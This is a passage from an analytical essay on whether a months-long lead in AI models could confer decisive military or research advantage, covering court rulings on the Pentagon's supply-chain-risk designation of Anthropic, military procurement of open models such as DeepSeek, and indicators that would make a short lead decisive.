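Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

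A country's lead in AI is therefore not automatically available to its armed forces. The American government doesn't own the leading models, and the company with the best one may refuse some uses. But one company's refusal matters less when others are only a few months behind. OpenAI, for example, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break with Anthropic. If automated research let one company pull far ahead, that company would have much more bargaining power with the government.

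China's government has more control over its suppliers. Segal describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the flow of civilian technology to the armed forces. He considers the stable relationship between the Communist Party and technology companies one of China's advantages, although their interests don't always align.

### Military use of open models

An armed force that stores an open model's weights can keep using the model without the developer's consent. For its 2025 report *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, Reuters studied Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records. It found DeepSeek's models in a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese armed forces that year, and Alibaba's Qwen in only one. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions.

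Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The claimed 3,600-fold speedup does not show whether the assessments were any good. Procurement notices show what an armed force wants to buy, and Reuters could not establish that all the systems existed. The notices are better evidence that Chinese forces are interested in open models than that the models help them fight better.

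American forces can use open models too. EdgeRunner AI, an American company, adapted a small open model from OpenAI using 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the adapted model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, on nearly all of the company's tests of military knowledge and tasks. The company designed the tests itself, and answering questions about combat is much easier than fighting. Still, the right data can apparently make up for a small model's large disadvantage in general ability on such work.

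The use of Claude in Iran in 2026 shows that armed forces will also use closed models when they can get them. Public accounts don't show how much difference Claude made, or whether an open model six months older would have done as well. Comparing the two models would be a better guide to the military value of a short lead than counting contracts.

### What would make a short lead decisive

For automated research, the clearest sign would be a lag, measured in months, that keeps growing over several generations of models even though the followers have good models and are trying to catch up. An increase from six months to nine could be measurement error, but an increase to well over a year would be hard to explain that way, especially if followers had copied the leader's previous model and still couldn't close the gap.

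A constant lag might also become decisive if progress were fast enough. If progress sped up eightfold, a six-month lead would equal four years of progress at the old pace. Observers should therefore look for important things that only the leader's newest model can do, and check whether they still matter six months later, when the followers' models can do them too.

For a short lead to be enough in war, an armed force would have to put the leader's model into regular use before its rivals had an equally good one, and win something that it could not have won with an older model. The gain would also have to last after the rivals caught up. Stealing a rival's plans for a few months would probably not be enough. Disabling its nuclear forces or destroying its chip factories would be, because the rival could not quickly undo the damage even if it had a better model six months later.
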